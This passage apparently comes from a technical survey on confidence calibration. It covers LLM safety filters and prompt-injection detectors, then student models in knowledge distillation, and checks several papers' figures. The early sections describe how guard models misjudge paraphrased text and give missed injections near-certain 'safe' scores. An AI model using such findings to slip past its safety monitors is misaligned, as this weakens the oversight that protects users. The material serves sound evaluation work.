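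*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The average calibration error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first version of Llama Guard on prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses. On one set of test prompts, most predictions by WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard had confidence above 90%.

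Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the text. WildGuard's calibration error on responses to adversarial prompts was 9.2% for Qwen's and 37.3% for Koala's. A developer who checks a filter on one chatbot's responses therefore learns little about its calibration on another's.

WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on the adversarial prompts themselves, but a calibration error of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the filter flags. Overconfidence cannot explain most of the calibration error, which Liu and colleagues present as a warning about reliability. An F1 score of 92.8% implies an accuracy of at least 86.6%, so even if WildGuard had given every answer a confidence of 1, its calibration error would have been at most 13.4%. If both figures are right, many of its answers to adversarial prompts must have been underconfident.

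Temperature scaling helped only slightly. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each filter on one dataset and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%. But the error of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated filter on responses, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A single temperature moves all confidences in the same direction, so it cannot correct a filter that is overconfident on some datasets and underconfident on others.

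Rewording a text can also change a filter's confidence, even if the meaning stays the same. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give the example of two polite refusals that a filter scored as 98% and 41% likely to be safe. They paraphrased chatbot responses and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed a filter's label. Across six filters, this happened for less than 1% of responses scored as at least 75% likely to be safe, and for 36% to 75% of those scored at 25% or lower. Round figures such as 50% and 75% suggest that the second group was small. Training the filters to score paraphrases alike reduced calibration error by up to 40%.

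Newer filters are not reliably better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing filters with their own, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and checks which label, "safe" or "unsafe", better helps it predict the missing words. The table shows six of the filters. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well the scores rank unsafe texts above safe ones.

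| Filter | AUPRC | Calibration error | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard | 92.7% | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7% | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| NemoGuard | 90.6% | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3% | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1% | 12.7% | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but was the worst calibrated of the six. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest calibration error, but it is unclear how much of this comes from its method. Lek and colleagues had the same network predict the label directly, but compared its classification performance and not its calibration.

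NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same calibration error, but Llama Guard 4's cross-entropy is more than three times higher. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily, so Llama Guard 4's errors probably have far more extreme scores. Llama Guard 4's average squared error, 12.65%, is almost equal to its calibration error, as it would be for a filter whose scores were all 0 or 1. If errors with scores near 0 or 1 account for nearly all of its cross-entropy, the correct label typically gets a score of about two in a million when the filter is wrong.

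Writing out reasoning before a verdict can push a classifier's scores to 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two filters for images and text. The filter that outputs only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. For the filter that reasons first, 99.8% of scores were 0 or 1, probably because the reasoning had already settled the verdict. With a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms at 1%, this filter caught only about a tenth of the unsafe content it caught without that limit.

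Models not specially trained as filters can also be overconfident. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports results for 14 combinations of model and dataset. With a typical prompt, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. The share of errors made with confidence above 90% ranged from 7.9% to 94.5%.

Calibration error averaged over all inputs can be low even when a detector is poorly calibrated on attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a language model in a document or other text. In the test on documents with hidden scams or misinformation, one version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 on the attacks alone.

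Only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so scoring every attack 0 would have added at most about 0.07 to the overall error. The detector gave the attacks an average score of 0.093, so at most 11 of the 60 scored 0.5 or higher. Its scores still ranked attacks above harmless documents fairly well, with an AUROC of 89%. With a threshold of 0.004, it missed only 13 attacks but flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents.

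Biswas emphasises that all three detectors classified the attacks they missed as safe with an average confidence of at least 99%. This was almost inevitable because the thresholds lay between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack had a "safe" score above 97%. The calibration error on attacks alone does not depend on the threshold, and it varied widely with the type of attack. For the same version of Prompt-Guard-2, it was 0.997 on hidden instructions, such as to translate or encode the output, but only 0.059 on jailbreak prompts, which are closer to what the detector was built to catch.

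## Confidence of student models in present-day distillation

Developers now use distillation mainly to get a small model to perform like a large one, or to improve a model by training it on a better-informed copy of itself. Students trained in these ways are often overconfident. They can copy a teacher's overconfidence, or learn to be certain of answers that only the teacher could justify. Overconfidence has a different cause in defensively distilled networks, where a change of temperature leaves the logits very large.

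### Inherited overconfidence

A perfect copy of an overconfident teacher would be just as overconfident, but small students are rarely perfect copies. Suppose a student cannot tell two five-choice questions apart. The teacher gives option A a score of 0.75 on the first question and option B a score of 0.75 on the second, and splits the rest evenly. The student's loss is lowest if it answers both questions with the average of the teacher's scores, which is 0.41 for both A and B.

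A student that answers A to both questions with 41% confidence is calibrated if the teacher's top choices are right 75% of the time, because the student is then right 41% of the time. If the teacher's top choices are right only 45% of the time, the student is right 29% of the time but is still 41% confident. The teacher's confidence then exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points and the student's by 11, so distillation passes on only part of the teacher's overconfidence.

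Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, measured something similar on algebra word problems with five possible answers. The teacher was a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the student was a text classifier with 86 million. They also trained a probe, a small network that predicts the answer from the teacher's internal values at all 28 layers. They trained the probe on the correct answers, then trained a second student on the probe's scores instead of the teacher's.

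| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 points |
| Student taught by the teacher | 48% | 26.6% | 21 points |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 2 points |
| Student taught by the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6 points |

Replacing the teacher's scores with the probe's cut the student's overconfidence from 21 points to 6, which is good evidence that the soft labels matter. How much of the 21 points came from the teacher is less clear. A student trained only on the correct answers may have been overconfident too, but Brown and Russell do not give its confidence. Its accuracy was 29.3%, and guessing would give 20%, so none of the students learned much about algebra. Average confidence can match average accuracy when a model is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, so the probe's figures do not prove that it is calibrated.

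### Softening the teacher

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, reduced a teacher's overconfidence directly, by dividing its logits by 1.5 before distillation. They tested this on photographs in 100 classes and split the calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part. The first part minus the second equals average confidence minus accuracy, so their figures also give the average confidence of each network:

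| Teacher and student | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet and ShuffleNet, ordinary | 79.4% | 88.7% | 72.7% | 89.6% |
| ResNet and ShuffleNet, softened | 79.4% | 78.8% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| Two wide ResNets, ordinary | 75.6% | 86.8% | 75.3% | 86.5% |
| Two wide ResNets, softened | 75.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 78.0% |

The students' confidence closely follows their teachers', even when their accuracy does not. The ordinary ShuffleNet is as confident as its teacher but about 7 points less accurate, so it is more overconfident (by 17 points, compared with 9 for its teacher). Softening the teacher reduced overconfident error from 16.9% to 8.5% in the ShuffleNet and from 11.1% to 2.9% in the wide ResNet.

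Softening the teacher works through a temperature mismatch opposite to the one in defensive distillation. Kim, Park and colleagues divided the student's logits by a temperature of 4 and the teacher's by 4 × 1.5 = 6. A student that matches these softened targets has logits two thirds the size of the teacher's. With two classes, a margin of 6 between the logits shrinks to 4, and confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.982. A developer could get much the same confidence by distilling without the extra softening and then dividing the student's logits by 1.5, but would miss the small gain in accuracy.

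Kim, Park and colleagues explain the gain by treating an overconfident teacher's scores as a mixture of calibrated scores and a hard label. In their experiments, the student's loss weighted the teacher's scores at 90% and the correct labels at 10%. If a fifth of the teacher's share acts as a hard label, hard labels make up 28% of the total weight instead of 10%, and the student learns less about how the classes resemble each other.

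They also distilled 17 different teachers into each of two students. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%. Calibration error cannot be the whole cause, however. When they softened the ResNet, its calibration error rose from 0.081 to 0.131 on the measure used in this comparison, which covers the scores of all classes, yet the student improved. They suggest that a slightly underconfident teacher offsets the certainty of the hard labels.

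### Full scores or only the top choice

The same teacher can produce a calibrated or an overconfident student, depending on how much of its output the student learns from. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Some students learned from all the teacher's scores and others only from its top choice. They kept the temperature at 1 throughout, which had worked best among values from 0.5 to 10.

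Suppose "tea" follows "a cup of" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%, and the teacher has learned these frequencies. A student trained on both scores learns to give "tea" a score of 0.6, which matches how often "tea" is correct. If the student is trained only on the teacher's top choice, its target is always "tea", so it learns to give "tea" a score close to 1 even though "tea" is still correct only 60% of the time.

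The teachers in the experiment were very well calibrated, with errors between 0.4% and 0.6%. Students with 198 million parameters were also well calibrated when they learned from the teacher's full scores, whatever the teacher's size, but overconfident when they learned from its top choice. When Busbridge and colleagues increased the training text from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion, calibration improved for the students that learned from full scores and worsened for the others.

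The top-choice students were less overconfident when the teacher was larger. Busbridge and colleagues found that these students were calibrated to the teacher, in that their confidence matched how often they agreed with its top choice. A larger teacher's choices are more often right, and they are probably harder for a small student to predict. Both would bring the student's confidence closer to its accuracy.

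Students that learned from the full scores of large teachers were less confident than those teachers, mainly on the tokens where the teacher was most confident. The students were still calibrated against the actual text. This fits the example of the two indistinguishable questions, where a student that learns the average of a calibrated teacher's scores is less confident than the teacher but also calibrated.

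Distillation does not always transfer calibration this well. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, illustrates this by plotting confidence against accuracy for a large teacher and a small student. One likely reason is repeated training data. Busbridge and colleagues mostly trained their language models on each text once, and used different texts for the teacher and the student. Kim, Park and colleagues trained their image classifiers on the same photographs 240 times. A teacher is usually more accurate on its own training images than on new ones, so high scores that are justified on those images can make a student overconfident on new ones.

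### A teacher that has seen the answer

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's scores for each token. Some recent versions use a single model in both roles. The model sees only the question when it acts as the student, but its prompt also includes a correct solution or other helpful information when it acts as the teacher. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference makes the student overconfident.

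The model is prompted to end each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85", and it is trained on these tokens along with the rest. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time on its own and 98% of the time when it is shown the solution. The student, which doesn't see the solution, should state a confidence of 0.5, but the teacher, which does, gives higher scores to a number close to 1.

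Let μ(x) be the model's chance of answering question x correctly on its own, and μ_T(x, z) its chance when it also has the information z. Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions:

- If z says anything about success beyond what the question reveals, no function of the question alone can equal μ_T(x, z). The best estimate from the question alone, measured by squared error, is μ(x).
- If z says anything about how to answer, the teacher's answers are less varied than the student's. Their entropy is lower by exactly the amount of information that z carries about the answer once the question is known.
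- If training uses only helpful information, the average of μ_T(x, z) is higher than the average of μ(x).

The bias toward overconfidence comes from the third proposition, which follows almost directly from its assumption that the extra information raises the success rate. The first two propositions do not imply overconfidence. According to the first, a student that predicted the teacher's success as well as it could would be calibrated. In the second, each of the teacher's distributions is sharper than the student's, but their average over values of z can be as spread out as before.

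The choice of loss may add to the bias. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises the student for choosing tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Suppose two solutions are equally likely to appear in the teacher's prompt, and the teacher gives a certain token a score of 0.9 with one and 0.6 with the other, with all the remaining probability on one other token. Ordinary soft-label training would lead a student that sees neither solution to the average, 0.75. The reverse divergence is lowest at the normalised geometric mean:

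$$\frac{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6}}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6}+\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.4}} \approx 0.79$$

This sharpens the student's scores somewhat, but far less than an 83-fold increase in the logits would.

Zhang and colleagues tested two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on requests that require calling the right software tool. One method included a reference answer in the teacher's prompt, and the other included a successful attempt by the model itself. The table gives the average stated confidence, with its excess over accuracy in brackets.

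| Model and task | Before distillation | Reference answers | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, chemistry | 89.7% (58.7 points) | 97.2% (48.1) | 93.5% (12.9) |
| Qwen3, tools | 97.1% (32.4) | 99.6% (32.0) | 97.3% (31.1) |
| Olmo 3, chemistry | 83.1% (49.3) | 88.2% (43.0) | 94.9% (31.9) |
| Olmo 3, tools | 91.1% (36.7) | 98.1% (30.5) | 98.5% (30.5) |

The models were already severely overconfident before distillation. Distillation raised their confidence in all eight comparisons, but it raised their accuracy by more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank every time. Zhang and colleagues write that distillation widened this gap, which contradicts their figures.

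The comparison with reinforcement learning also weakens the case that the teacher's extra information causes the overconfidence. GRPO, a standard method that rewards correct answers and has no teacher with extra information, left the models about as badly calibrated as distillation on successful attempts. Its calibration error was higher in three of the four cases, for example 35.3% against 28.6% for Olmo 3 on chemistry. The teacher's extra information may well raise the student's confidence, but rewarding only correct answers seems to be enough to keep a model overconfident.

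Stated confidence can also become so high that it no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measure how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen3 on the tool task, distillation on reference answers lowered this share from 40% to 9%. When they trained the model on chemistry first and then on tools, the share fell to 0% at an average confidence of 99.9%, so no threshold could have singled out the right answers. But the share rose for Qwen3 on chemistry and for Olmo 3 on tools.

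One proposed remedy is to replace the confidence that the student learns to state. The student attempts each training question eight times without help, and the share of correct attempts becomes the target. If five attempts succeed, the training text and the teacher's prompt both give a confidence of 0.625. The rest of the answer stays the same, so the student can still learn from the teacher how to solve the problem.

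With reference answers, this lowered Qwen3's average confidence on the tool task from 99.6% to 69.9%, almost equal to its accuracy of 70.6%. The calibration error was still 22.8%, so the model must have been overconfident on some requests and underconfident on others. On chemistry it became underconfident by 11.8 points on average. Accuracy did not fall in either case. A rival method that adds a miscalibration penalty to the reinforcement learning reward had a similar calibration error on chemistry (14.3%, against 14.1% for the new method with successful attempts) but lower accuracy (65.8% against 80.3%).

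All these figures describe confidence that the model states in words. Zhang and colleagues argue that on-policy distillation also enlarges the logits, but do not measure this. Stated confidence can differ widely from softmax confidence, since a model can write "0.6" while giving those tokens a softmax score of 0.99.

### Teaching uncertainty on purpose

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, change the teacher's scores where they are most misleading. They first retrain the teacher with a reward for spreading its scores on examples that it finds hard or gets wrong. If its top choice is still wrong, they move part of that class's score to the correct class. They move either half the wrong class's score or 70% of its lead over the correct class, whichever is smaller. For example, if the teacher gives a wrong class 0.8 and the correct one 0.1, these amounts are 0.40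 and 0.49, so they move 0.40. The student then learns from a score of 0.4 for the wrong class and 0.5 for the correct one, and the scores of all other classes stay the same.

The experiments used small text classifiers on five tasks and measured calibration error only on wrong answers. Accuracy on these answers is zero by definition, so the error equals the classifier's average confidence when it is wrong.

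| Task | Classes | Three other distillation methods | Calibrated teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking questions (Banking77) | 77 | 75–86% | 28% |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 150 | 73–86% | 24% |
| Requests to an assistant (MASSIVE) | 60 | 69–83% | 59% |
| Types of question (TREC) | 6 | 87–95% | 57% |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 79–97% | 80% |

The improvement is large on the banking questions, but there is none on the news articles. Kim, Kim and colleagues expect less benefit when there are few classes, because a teacher then has fewer plausible alternatives to divide its scores among. With two classes, correcting the teacher amounts to little more than changing its temperature.

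Lower confidence on errors would help little if confidence on right answers fell just as much. That did not happen on the banking questions, where confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for ordinary distillation. The smaller of the two students also became more accurate on this task, at 91.2% compared with 80.8%.

A student can also learn uncertainty from blended images. Mixup, a common training technique, takes a weighted average of two training images and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a label of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) train the student on such blends, using soft labels from a teacher that was trained without them.

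Medina and colleagues compare the teacher's scores on a blended image with the same blend of its scores on the two original images. They conclude that the difference mostly reflects the teacher's confusion over unfamiliar images and reveals little about how the classes resemble each other. Students trained on the blends still became more accurate, and their overconfidence fell to about a tenth of the baseline's. Their scores also changed more evenly from one image to another than the teacher's did, which they cannot have learned by copying the teacher. Medina and colleagues report that a teacher's calibration passes to the student separately from its accuracy, and that adjusting the distillation temperature improves one at the expense of the other.

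Huang has the small model output a range of possible distributions instead of a single set of scores. The range is built to contain the large model's distribution with high probability. In an extension, the small model answers only when its decision is expected to agree with the large model's, and passes on the remaining inputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and attacked ones

These results show how far to trust a student's confidence on average, but not whether it would reveal an attack, because none of them comes from attacked inputs. Kim, Kim and colleagues ran the nearest test, training classifiers on banking questions and then giving them text from other tasks. Their student told CLINC150 requests apart from banking questions with an AUROC of 94.5%, slightly above the 93.9% of the best competing method, but nobody had chosen those requests to get past the detector.

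A rough calculation suggests that ordinary distillation hides minimal adversarial examples much less than defensive distillation does. Dividing the teacher's logits by 1.5 removed most of the overconfidence in the wide ResNets of Kim, Park and colleagues, so the ordinary student's logits were probably about 1.5 times too large. An attack that stops at a logit margin of 0.1 on a calibrated student would then stop at 0.15 on the overconfident one, and confidence in the wrong answer would rise only from 0.525 to 0.537. To reach 0.999, the logits would have to be about 69 times as large as the calibrated student's.
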